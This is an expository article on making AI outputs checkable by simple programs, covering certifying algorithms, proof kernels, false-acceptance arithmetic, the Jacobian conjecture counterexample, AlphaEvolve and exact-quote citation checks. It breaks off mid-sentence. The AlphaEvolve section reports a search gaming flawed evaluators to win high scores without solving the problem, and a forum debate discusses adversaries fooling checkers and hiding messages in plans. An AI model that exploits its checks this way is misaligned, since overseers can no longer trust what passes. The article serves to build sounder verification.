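# Constraining AI Outputs to Forms a Simple Program Can Check

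## How a simple program can check work it could not do

Some AI systems must answer in a form that a short program can check. The answer might have to contain an exact quote from a named document, or be a value of a fixed type, a formal proof, or code that passes a set of tests. The program discards any output that fails. Large language models are hard to inspect and make unpredictable mistakes, whereas a person can read all of a program that is a few dozen lines long. People who rely on the answer still need to trust the program and the condition it enforces, but they don't need to trust the model as much.

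Factoring is a simple example. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while by hand, but checking that 83 × 97 is correct takes a few seconds. For a number with several hundred digits, the standard factoring methods would take longer than anyone could wait, while a program could still multiply the proposed factors in a fraction of a second. The check works the same way regardless of who proposed the factors or whether they were guessing.

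The *generator* is the AI model that produces the answer, and the *checker* is the ordinary program that accepts or rejects it. The *specification* is the exact condition the checker tests. In this example, both numbers must be whole and greater than 1, and their product must be the number in question. A *certificate* is the part of an output included so the checker can test the claim. If the question were only whether 8,051 is prime, the answer would be "no", and the factors 83 and 97 would be its certificate.

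A checker is *sound* if it never accepts an output that violates the specification, and *complete* if it accepts every output that meets it. A checker that cannot process numbers longer than a thousand digits is incomplete, so it discards some correct outputs. An unsound checker accepts some wrong outputs, which is usually worse. The share of wrong outputs that a checker accepts is its *false acceptance rate*.

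A sound checker can still enforce the wrong specification. If someone wants the prime factors of 1,001 but uses the specification above, the checker will accept 7 × 143, even though 143 is 11 × 13. The difference between what the checker tests and what people want to know is the *specification gap*, and better programming of the checker does not close it. The checker, compiler, hardware and definitions make up the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for an acceptance to mean anything. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes a version of the Pentium chip that got some divisions wrong because a lookup table was incomplete. A flawless checker that tested factors by division could have given a wrong verdict on that chip.

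A program can enforce a constraint while the generator is writing or after it has finished. Language models write one token, a word or fragment of a word, at a time. At each step, constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a required format, so a malformed answer never appears. This works for conditions that a program can test on an unfinished answer. It can force the output to be two whole numbers, but it cannot in practice make them the factors of a given number, because deciding whether the digits so far could begin a factor is as hard as factoring. For such conditions, the checker tests the output once it is finished, and if the output fails, the generator tries again.

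The program's verdict can serve as a gate that determines whether an answer reaches the user, or as a training reward that pushes the generator toward whatever passes. A false acceptance at a gate lets one wrong answer through, but in training it makes the generator more likely to produce that kind of wrong answer again.

### Origins

Checks of this sort are much older than computers. McConnell and colleagues find one in al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra, which describes a partial test of whether a multiplication is correct. The modern theory begins with Blum and Kannan's *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Blum and Kannan wanted to check whether a program gave the right answer on one particular input, which is a narrower question than whether it is right on every input. As McConnell and colleagues summarise it, the checker is a randomised program that may run the program being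 checked on other inputs. If that program is right on every input, the checker very probably accepts. If it is wrong on the given input, the checker very probably rejects. If it is right on the given input but wrong on some other, the checker may accept or reject.

Blum and Kannan mostly checked programs as they were, without extra output. Certifying algorithms add that output, and a bug in LEDA, a library of graph and geometry programs, prompted much of their development. In 1991 LEDA gained a test for whether a graph, a network of points and lines, is planar, meaning it can be drawn on paper with no two lines crossing. The test used an algorithm well known to be correct, but in 1993 a researcher sent Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, who ran the project, a planar drawing of a graph that their program had classified as non-planar. They needed some days to find the mistake, and concluded that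 a program should justify each answer in a way its user can easily check.

For a planar graph, the certificate is a drawing without crossings, or a list that encodes one. For a non-planar graph, it is a copy, somewhere inside the graph, of one of two small patterns that cannot be drawn without a crossing. To trust the check, the user needs to know only that a graph containing one of these patterns cannot be planar, which is easy to prove. The converse, that every non-planar graph contains one of the patterns, is a famous theorem with a hard proof, and it guarantees that a working program can always produce a certificate. McConnell and colleagues also insist that the checker be simple, whereas Blum and Kannan allowed any reasonably fast program and assumed it was correct.

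Logicians arrived at a similar design separately. A proof assistant is software for writing formal proofs and checking every step. Robin Milner built one at Stanford in 1972, and Gordon's *From LCF to HOL* recounts that its stored proofs used up the memory. Milner's next system, at Edinburgh, kept only the theorems and arranged the code so that nothing except the rules of inference could create one. The software that searches for proofs can be elaborate, but its results must pass through what the University of Cambridge's *Publications on LCF and HOL* calls a "small trusted kernel". A rival tradition stores the whole proof so that a sceptic can recheck it with an independent program. Paulson's *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022) compares the two. Paulson's larger worry, another case of the specification gap, applies to both: if the definitions or the theorem statement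 are wrong, a fully checked proof means nothing. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) applies the kernel idea to AI, treating the kernel as the trusted base to which less reliable, learned checkers must be tied.

### Which tasks are easy to check

Mehlhorn and Milner wanted protection against bugs. The AI researcher Jason Wei gave easy checks a much larger role in his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, needs a way to assign rewards, so a task with a good check can be used for training. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check.

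Wei spells out what "easy to check" requires:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely;
- the check can rank solutions, and not merely pass or fail them.

Wei's main evidence is the record of AI benchmarks. Nearly all the popular benchmarks of the previous ten years met every condition except the ranking, and AI had solved most of them. Another example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that guesses and checks on a huge scale, on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. The benchmark record is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wei notes that a benchmark that didn't meet these conditions would struggle to become popular. If so, the record contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. It supports the claim that AI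 can solve checkable tasks, but is much weaker evidence about how AI does on other tasks.

Wei points out that preparation can move a task along this scale by making it easier to check. Once someone has written the answer key to a mathematics contest or a thorough set of tests for a program, each new attempt takes moments to judge. But without the key, Kim notes in *rethinking verifiability*, checking a contest answer is almost as hard as solving the problem. An answer key therefore works well as a reward in training, where the answers are already known, but it can't serve as a gate on a problem that nobody has solved.

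A task can also become easier to check as models get better at it. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* scores successive models on reproducing an experiment, with 14 requirements. Almost every attempt failed to reproduce the experiment correctly until GPT-5, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. In 2023 the attempts were so poor that a checker would have found little difference between them, and the task would have looked unsuited to training by reward.

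Disagreement about what counts as good is a harder limit. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no deterministic checker can be perfectly accurate where people irreducibly disagree about the right answer. One fixed verdict cannot match two people who differ, so a simple program cannot perfectly check a good deal of what people ask AI for.

It is less clear whether harder tasks are also harder to check. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted the tool calls that models made to find obscure facts on the web and to check a proposed answer. Checking took fewer calls on most of the tasks, and its advantage grew with difficulty. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues nearly the opposite about research delegated to AI agents. It holds that the work most worth delegating is the hardest to verify,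 because a reader has to rebuild the agent's reasoning before judging it, and this takes more effort the deeper the reasoning is. Both can be right, because a proposed answer to a search question comes with conditions that one can look up one by one, while a finished analysis usually does not.

### The objection from LessWrong

The LessWrong forum post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* disputes the intuition that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one. It traces that intuition to NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Most experts believe that checking is easier than solving within NP, but this class is defined by easy checking, so this doesn't show that checking is easier in general. Outside NP, checking can be harder. For example, it is easy to write a program that halts, but no program can decide, for every possible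 program, whether that program halts.

One commenter replied that borderline cases aren't a problem if you can reject them. If you ask for a tall pile of sand and get one barely over six inches, you can ask for a taller one. If you ask for a program that halts and get one you can't understand, you can send it back. The post's author answered that this works only when nobody is trying to fool you, because an adversary looks for a case that seems clear but isn't. In the author's view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers may miss things, and writing secure software is easier than establishing that a given piece of software is secure.

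The commenter then argued that although it may be very hard to tell whether code has a security hole, it is usually easy to confirm a hole once somebody points it out, and other AI systems can do that. The author replied that the lack of known counterexamples is weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to notice a flaw too subtle to confirm. The commenter answered that people can look for such cases, and that some results from the underhanded C contest, whose competitors hide bad behaviour in innocent-looking code, had turned out to be fairly easy for laypeople to recognise once somebody explained the trick. Another participant objected that finding and fixing one flaw after another never gives people the assurance they want, which is that none remain.

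The most useful reply for designing constrained systems came from another commenter, who wrote that the halting example goes wrong because the generator gave no support for its claim. The fix is to require the generator to submit each program with a proof that it halts, and to reject any pair whose proof is too hard to check. The same requirement resolves another example in the thread. Multiplying two primes is an easy way to make a number with exactly two prime factors, but it is very hard to confirm that a given large number has exactly two. If the generator has to supply the two primes, confirming it is easy.

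This approach gives up completeness to keep soundness, so the checker will reject some programs that do halt. An adversary gains nothing by making an output obscure, because the checker rejects whatever it cannot verify. The adversary can still look for outputs that meet the specification but are not what anybody wanted.

Some claims also have no easy certificate. Claims that something is absent are especially awkward to certify. One commenter's example is the claim that a plan contains no hidden message, which reading the plan does not settle. Graph theory has a milder case. Naming two points is enough to show that removing them would break a network apart, but showing that no such pair exists takes something much longer. McConnell and colleagues reported in 2010 that programs could decide whether such a pair exists in time proportional to the size of the network, while the best certifying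 methods for the general case took time that grew with the square of the number of points.

### Retrying until something passes

Multiplying two proposed factors checks a factorization exactly. Many useful checks are inexact, and people usually apply them by letting the generator retry until an output passes. We can then calculate how strongly a pass indicates that the output is correct.

Suppose that each attempt is independent and correct with probability p, that the checker accepts every correct answer, and that it accepts a wrong one with probability e, its false acceptance rate. One attempt then yields an accepted correct answer with probability p and an accepted wrong answer with probability (1 − p)e. Anything else leads to another attempt under the same odds. The number of attempts therefore drops out, and the probability that the answer finally accepted is wrong is

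(1 − p)e / (p + (1 − p)e).

With a checker that lets through 1% of wrong answers, this gives:

| Chance that one attempt is correct | Average attempts until acceptance | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1% |
| 5% | 17 | 16% |
| 1% | 50 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91 | 91% |

The same checker, used in every row, is excellent on a task that the generator gets right half the time, but its approval is close to worthless on one that the generator almost never gets right. Hard tasks produce far more wrong answers per right one, so the 1% of wrong answers that the checker accepts can outnumber the right answers. An error rate that is low enough for easy tasks may therefore be too high for hard ones, which are the tasks people most want help with.

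*Odds Law* (2026) states the same result in a more memorable form. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the ratio of the checker's acceptance rate for correct answers to its rate for wrong ones. In the table, that ratio is 100. Odds of 1 to 19 therefore become 100 to 19, so an accepted answer is probably correct. If the odds start at 1 to 999, they rise only to 100 to 999, and an accepted answer is still probably wrong.

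Experiments support the arithmetic. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) paired twelve language models as generators with the same twelve as checkers and allowed up to ten attempts per problem. They predicted the gain from the share of accepted answers that were correct, and the prediction tracked the measured gain more closely at ten attempts than at three. They also found that strong models were more prone to accept wrong answers from themselves and closely related models, which raises e where one hoped it would be low. A short program isn't related to any of the generators, but it always accepts the same kinds of wrong answer, and some generators produce these more often than others.

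Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often a checker accepts wrong programs on short programming problems. They used a small set of tests as the checker, then ran a much larger set to see which accepted programs were correct. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often, and some of these models could not match a single attempt by a stronger model however many times they retried.

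Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, show how a mixture of easy and hard tasks makes matters worse. The model solved 87% of attempts on easy problems and 13% on hard ones, and a quarter of wrong programs passed the small test set. With those numbers, the formula implies that about 4% of accepted programs are wrong on easy problems and about 63% on hard ones. Each rejection also makes it more likely that the problem is hard. Hard problems made up 42% of the set, but the chance of facing one rises to 83% after one rejection and 97% after two, so programs accepted after several rejections are more likely to be wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best policy for all four models they plotted was to stop after five attempts or fewer, even if computing was free.

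The same thing happens when people use accepted answers as training data. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out that heavy sampling gives very hard problems more chances to produce something that passes. For the problem in the bottom row of the table, the chance of contributing any accepted solution to the training set rises from about 8% with 8 attempts to about 94% with 256. In both cases, about nine in ten accepted solutions are wrong.

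*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes checking one answer repeatedly from drawing new answers. Repeated checks help only if the checker is randomised, as Blum and Kannan's was, because a majority vote over independent runs on the same answer can then lower its error rate. Drawing new answers doesn't lower that rate. A deterministic checker returns the same verdict on an answer every time, so reducing its errors requires a stricter check. By the formula, if a generator is right once in a thousand attempts, keeping wrong answers to 1% of those accepted requires a false acceptance rate of about 1 in 100,000. Multiplying two proposed factors has a false acceptance rate of zero, so with a check like that the same generator would take a thousand attempts, on average, to produce an answer that is certainly right.

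## Counterexamples and constructions checked by calculation

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, is false. He gave a counterexample that came out of work with the company's model Claude Fable 5, and the calculation that settles the question fits on a sheet of paper. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians have since confirmed the result.

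### The Jacobian conjecture

The conjecture, which Fortune (2026) traces to the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller, concerns polynomial maps. A polynomial map takes one or more numbers and returns just as many, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The map that takes (x, y) to (x + y², y) is reversible, because the second output is y, and subtracting y² from the first gives x. The map that takes x to x² is not reversible, because 3 and −3 both go to 9.

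The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or squashes space near each point. With one variable, it is the ordinary derivative. Wherever the determinant isn't zero, the map is reversible nearby, meaning that no two points close enough to that spot land in the same place. Keller conjectured that if a polynomial map's determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, the whole map is reversible and its inverse is also a polynomial map. With one variable this is easy to prove, because a polynomial with a constant non-zero derivative is a straight line.

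To refute the conjecture, it is enough to give one map with a constant non-zero determinant and two different points that it sends to the same place. Fable's map has three variables. With x, y and z as the inputs, Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) gives the three outputs as

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

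The certificate consists of these formulas and three points: (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). The map sends all three to (−1/4, 0, 0), though two would have been enough.

Checking the points takes a few minutes by hand. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The first output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

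Checking the determinant takes longer. The checker differentiates each output with respect to each variable, puts the nine results in a three-by-three grid and expands the determinant. When x is 0, the rows are (3yz + 7y³, 8y, 1), (3z + 12y², 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0). Only one of the six products in the expansion is nonzero, so the determinant is −2 for all y and z. For other values of x the expansion has many more terms, but all the terms containing a variable cancel, leaving −2.

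Software does all of this almost instantly. The Quantum Calculus blog post *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a few lines of code in the algebra program Mathematica that check the map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it in the proof assistant Isabelle. Their entry, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, is dated the day of the announcement, and they note that checks in Lean, another proof assistant, appeared that day too.

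None of these checks relies on what a model says about the result, which may be unreliable. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample was found. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample, which did not answer the question.

Finding the map was harder than checking it. Its highest-degree output has degree seven, and the Jacobian determinant of three polynomials of that degree could have degree up to 18. Such a determinant would have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, all of which must be zero. (Tao's post prints 1,299, but the formula beside it gives 1,329.) A degree-seven polynomial in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so three have 360. Tao concluded that a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find such a map.

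The specification gap is tiny here, but a carelessly written checker could widen it. Algebra programs often save time by keeping only the remainders after division by a prime. If the prime is 5, the derivative of x − x⁵ becomes 1, because 5x⁴ leaves no remainder. The map also sends 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 all to 0. A checker that used only these remainders would therefore accept x − x⁵ as a counterexample, even though the conjecture is true in one variable.

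### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve produces and tests thousands of candidates, whereas Alpöge posted a single map. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues built the system at Google DeepMind and describe it in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The user supplies a starting program, which can be crude, and an *evaluator*, a checker that returns a score instead of only accepting or rejecting.

AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs and their scores. In each round, it picks one program and shows it to a language model, along with some other past attempts and their scores. The model proposes changes to the code. AlphaEvolve applies them, scores the new program with the evaluator and stores the result. Later rounds build on the better programs.

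In mathematics, the evolving program is usually a search method. It receives the best object so far and has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to find a better one. A single slow call to a language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates. The search method may be too messy for anyone to understand, but this doesn't affect the check, which is done only on the object.

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and found a better one on about 20%.

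One of the improvements concerns the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. The certificate is a list of 593 points with whole-number coordinates, none of them at the origin. The checker confirms that every point is closer to the origin than any two points are to each other. In the triangle formed by the origin and any two of the points, the side between those two points is then the longest, so the angle at the origin is at least 60 degrees, which is enough to keep two neighbouring spheres from overlapping. The checker compares 175,528 pairs, and it makes no rounding errors because squared distances between whole-number points are whole numbers.

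Another result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. Each of the 48 multiplications combines a weighted sum of entries from one matrix with a weighted sum from the other, and each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of the 48 products. The weights, some of them complex numbers, are the certificate. To check them, a program expands these sums and products into 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients, which must be 1 in the 64 places where the schoolbook method has a term and 0 everywhere else. The search works with decimals, so the evaluator first rounds each weight to the nearest whole or half number, and an approximate solution passes only if rounding makes it exact.

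With a check this strict, the generator can be quite weak. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, a follow-up on 67 problems, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) compared an expensive language model with a much cheaper one on a problem about the overlap of a function with its own mirror image. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but was still the most economical way to beat the published bound, costing a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheaper model couldn't find the most elaborate constructions.

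Other groups have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source one and reports that the system equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Google now sells AlphaEvolve as a cloud service, and customers still define the scores themselves, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*.

### When a high score is wrong

The evaluators for spheres and matrices test exactly the property mathematicians wanted, but some evaluators only estimate the property of interest. Novikov and colleagues used a simulator that replayed past workloads to score candidate rules for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google deployed the winning rule across its machines, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. The rule only ranks machines that the existing scheduler has found able to run the job. If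 the simulator had been misleading, Google might have wasted capacity, but the rule could not have sent a job to a machine that couldn't run it.

Another task was to speed up part of the code that runs language models. The evaluator compared the new code's results with the old code's on random inputs. This can miss an error that occurs only on rare inputs, so human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. AlphaEvolve can also use a language model to grade qualities such as simplicity, but those grades rely on a model's judgement, which a simple checker was supposed to avoid.

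Georgiev and colleagues report what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve got high scores by exploiting flaws in the set-up without solving the problem. Some of the flaws came from replacing a condition on infinitely many points with a test at finitely many. For example, if a function must never be negative but the evaluator checks it only at points on a grid, the function can pass and still be negative between them. Other flaws came from unreliable answers by cheap language models. In some cases the search also drifted toward trivial solutions that met the stated conditions.

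This is worse than the retrying in the previous section, where every attempt had the same chance of being wrongly accepted. AlphaEvolve builds new candidates from those that scored well. If one scored well by exploiting a flaw in the checker, AlphaEvolve carries the exploit into later candidates and refines it, so the false acceptance rate can rise as the search continues.

A little mathematics can often close such a gap. Suppose the grid points are 0.001 apart and the function's slope is provably never steeper than 10. No point is more than 0.0005 from the grid, so the function can fall at most 0.005 below its value at the nearest grid point. If the evaluator requires a value above 0.005 at every grid point, any function that passes is positive everywhere. The evaluator will also reject some positive functions that come close to zero.

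A score also has to guide the search, and the score that does this best is not always the best test of the final answer. One of Georgiev and colleagues' problems asks for cylinders that all touch one another. The obvious score counts the cylinders that touch, but a score based on the distances between them worked better and faster because it rewards small improvements. It also rewards cylinders that almost touch, which do not solve the problem. A sensible approach is to search with a score that gives partial credit, then apply an exact check to the result.

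Accounts differ on how much work a good evaluator takes. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, subject experts worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints and the scoring that led to valid solutions. Part of the difference is probably that a published mathematical problem already has a written specification. But scoring can be delicate even in pure mathematics. *On the number of symmetric chain decompositions of the minuscule lattices* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve to count ways of dividing up certain ordered sets, found the system sensitive to the scoring function. In one family of cases, an earlier paper already had better bounds.

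### Random checks with a known error rate

The chance that a random test misses an error can be bounded. Suppose a generator gives a matrix C as the product of two n × n matrices A and B. Multiplying A by B the schoolbook way takes n³ multiplications. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster test in the 1970s. The checker picks a random list r of n zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. Each of the three products takes about n² steps.

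For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the generator gives the last entry as 51. If r is (1, 0), both sides come to (19, 43) and the checker misses the error. If r is (0, 1), one side is (22, 50) and the other is (22, 51), so the checker catches it. Of the four possible lists, only (0, 1) and (1, 1) expose the error.

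If C is wrong, the difference between C and the true product has a non-zero entry somewhere, say in column j of some row. Multiplying that row by r gives this entry times the jth number in r, plus a contribution from the other columns. Changing the jth number from 0 to 1 changes the total whatever the other columns contribute, so at most one of the two choices can make it zero. The checker therefore misses the error at most half the time, and it always passes a correct C.

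Each round uses a new random list, so the rounds are independent, and a wrong answer passes all 20 with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, the 20 rounds take about 60 million steps, compared with a billion to multiply the matrices directly. By the formula in the previous section, even if a generator is right only once in a thousand attempts, only about 0.1% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

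The bound holds for every wrong matrix, including one that an adversary chose, provided the checker draws r only once the generator's answer is fixed. A generator with access to r could produce errors that cancel out in the check. Comparing new code with old code on random inputs gives no such bound, since the new code may fail on only one input in a trillion.

The same idea works on the Jacobian determinant. The checker could test the determinant at one random point, with exact arithmetic, instead of expanding it. If the determinant were not −2 everywhere, then adding 2 to it would give a non-zero polynomial of degree at most 18. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits how often such a polynomial can be zero. If the checker picks each coordinate at random from 18 million whole numbers, the chance of getting zero is at most one in a million.

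### What a calculation leaves open

All these certificates show that something exists. The 593 spheres prove that the kissing number in 11 dimensions is at least 593, but they don't rule out 594. A single map could refute the Jacobian conjecture because it was a claim about all maps, but even if the conjecture had been true, no number of examples satisfying it would have proved it. Fable's map refutes it in three dimensions and, with extra variables left unchanged, in every higher dimension. The two-variable case is still open, and a long search without a counterexample wouldn't settle it.

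Some claims that no solution exists have short certificates. For example, no numbers satisfy both x + y = 3 and 2x + 2y = 7, because doubling the first equation and subtracting it from the second leaves 0 = 1. But a claim about infinitely many cases, such as the Riemann hypothesis, usually needs a proof and a program that can check it, such as Lean.

Georgiev and colleagues ran into this limit with Kakeya sets. In a p × p × p grid of points, where p is a prime and the coordinates wrap around at the edges, a Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make it small. AlphaEvolve found a recipe that uses p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points whenever p leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. The evaluator had scored the recipe on many primes, but this could not prove that it works for all of them. Deep Think, another Google system, supplied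 proofs, and in one instance a third system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into one that Lean could check. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the mathematicians checked the proof by hand.

Checking a result by calculation also doesn't show why it is true. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen tried to explain Fable's map. They could explain which combinations of variables appear in it, but not the coefficients of those combinations.

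Tao's post goes further by rebuilding the map from the multiplication of polynomials. The product of a linear polynomial and a quadratic one is a cubic. A typical cubic splits into three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, with the product of the other two as the quadratic. Three different pairs therefore give the same cubic, which is why the map sends three points to the same point. A small change to a pair moves its factors only slightly, so one can still tell which factor is which as long as the linear polynomial shares no root with the quadratic. Multiplication can therefore be reversed near any such pair, but not over all pairs at once.

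These pairs form a space with too many dimensions, so Tao fixes the scale of the two polynomials and then restricts the space to a three-dimensional slice. A polynomial change of variables turns one type of slice into ordinary three-dimensional space, and this gives Fable's map. Tao can verify this step in coordinates but has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for why it works.

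## Answers that must carry exact quotes from their sources

Arithmetic cannot confirm the answers to most questions, but when an answer is in a document, the generator can quote the passage it relies on as a certificate. A program can then run a *verbatim check*, a string comparison that tests whether the quote occurs in the named source. The check can be a single line of code, and it catches invented quotes whichever model wrote them. It does not test whether a quote supports the claim attached to it.

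### GopherCite

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, one of the first systems built this way. DeepMind made it from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. GopherCite passes the user's question to Google Search, reads the pages that come back and writes a claim, the title of a page and a quote from that page. Special punctuation marks off the three parts so that a program can separate them. For a question about Scooby-Doo, GopherCite gives the claim "A Great Dane dog", the title of the article on the cartoon, and a sentence from that article that mentions "their talking Great Dane named Scooby-Doo".

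GopherCite can write its claim freely, but once it opens a quote, constrained decoding allows only words copied from the retrieved text. Even without this constraint, the model copied its quotes perfectly about 75% of the time after brief training on good examples.

Code could guarantee that a quote was real, but Menick and colleagues used paid raters to judge whether it supported the claim. The raters assessed whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether its quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The researchers used about 33,000 comparisons between answers to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer raters will prefer. GopherCite then drafted up to 64 answers to each question and returned the one that the reward model scored highest.

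Raters found GopherCite's answers plausible and supported for 80% of 115 factual questions and for 67% of 121 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Answers and evidence prepared by human annotators scored 83.5% on the factual questions. GopherCite could also reply "I don't know" when the predicted rating was low. When it declined roughly the third of questions with the lowest predicted ratings, its scores on the rest rose to 90% for the factual questions and 80% for the Reddit questions.

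Much of this success came from learning which passage to quote. On the Reddit questions, an early version that had only seen a few examples in its prompt scored 21%, even though constrained decoding ensured that all its quotes were real. Another early version wrote only the answer, and a simple program then picked out the sentences that shared the most wording with it. This version scored 42%. The two versions differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but both failed more often than not despite quoting only real text.

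GopherCite did much worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out popular falsehoods. Raters judged 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% true and informative, about the same as for Gopher without quotes. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

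Menick and colleagues attribute part of this to the quote requirement. If no page denies that Red Bull makes people grow wings, a model can find a quote for the false answer but not for the true one. A quote can also be true but unrepresentative, such as a line from a study that later studies failed to replicate. They suggest having an opposing model look for quotes against the claim.

### What counts as a match

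An exact comparison rejects many quotes that a reader would accept. The source may have a line break where the model wrote a space, a curly quotation mark where it wrote a straight one, or a footnote mark that it left out. Practical checkers therefore allow some differences, and each one they allow changes which quotes can pass.

Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, set out their allowances in unusual detail. They built a collection of 1,915 questions and answers about Canadian federal law, using language models to write both. Each answer quotes the statute it relies on, and a program sorts the quotes into six tiers:

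- **exact:** identical to a stretch of the statute, character for character;
- **normalised:** identical once the program has evened out the spacing and removed the marks for bold and italic text;
- **cleaned:** identical once it has also removed quotation marks, section notes and final punctuation;
- **assembled:** made up of separate fragments that all occur in the statute;
- **partial:** made up of fragments, at least half of which occur in the statute;
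- **unsupported:** everything else.

Xu and colleagues discarded any question with a partial or unsupported quote. They needed the assembled tier because the model often joined the opening words of a provision to one of its subparagraphs, skipping the ones in between. This is a legitimate way to quote a statute, but a search for the whole string would flag it as invented.

Even an exact quote can mislead. In one statute in the collection, subsection 4(1) prohibits non-Canadians from buying residential property, but subsection 4(4) exempts foreign states that buy it for diplomatic purposes. Someone who read only an exact quote of 4(1) could wrongly conclude that an embassy may not buy a house for its staff.

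Evening out the spacing adds little risk in ordinary prose, but in a table or list it can join neighbouring entries into what looks like one sentence. Removing section notes is safe unless one of them changes the meaning, such as a note that the provision has been repealed.

Joining fragments is much riskier. Three fragments of the same statute can be joined to read "it is prohibited for … a foreign state … to purchase, directly or indirectly, any residential property". Each fragment occurs in subsection 4(1) or 4(4), so the quote meets the definition of the assembled tier, yet it contradicts the exemption. A rule that fragments must keep their original order would reject this quote, because "a foreign state" comes after the words about purchasing in the statute, but it would still accept a quote that skipped an "unless".

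A checker also needs a minimum quote length, since a single common word occurs in almost any document. GopherCite's training penalised very short quotes, and Xu and colleagues instructed their question-writing model not to treat a section number on its own as evidence.

Their results suggest that the looser tiers mostly forgive formatting. They trained a small model on the collection and tested it on statutes it had not been trained on. When the model was given the statute, 69% of its quotes matched exactly or differed only in spacing, and the looser tiers raised this to 80%. Without the statute, the figures were 16% and 17%. If loose matching let in many invented quotes, it should have raised the match rate most when the model quoted from memory, but there it added only one percentage point. The check is good at catching invented quotes, and it rejected the other 83% of those from memory.

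### Fourteen models answer clinical questions

A doctor reading an answer with a quote beside each claim can in principle check the answer without opening another document. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured how often current models make that possible. They had a language model write 222 questions from four American guidelines, on blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and preventing heart disease. A third asked for a fact, a third described a patient, and a third asked how to discuss a decision with a patient.

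Fourteen models answered every question. Each received the same guideline sections and an instruction to reply in two or three short sentences, attaching a section identifier and a short exact quote to every claim. Zhang and colleagues then put the answers through what they call a *claim funnel*, which counts the claims left after each test. The 674 sentences written by Anthropic's claude-opus-5 show how it works:

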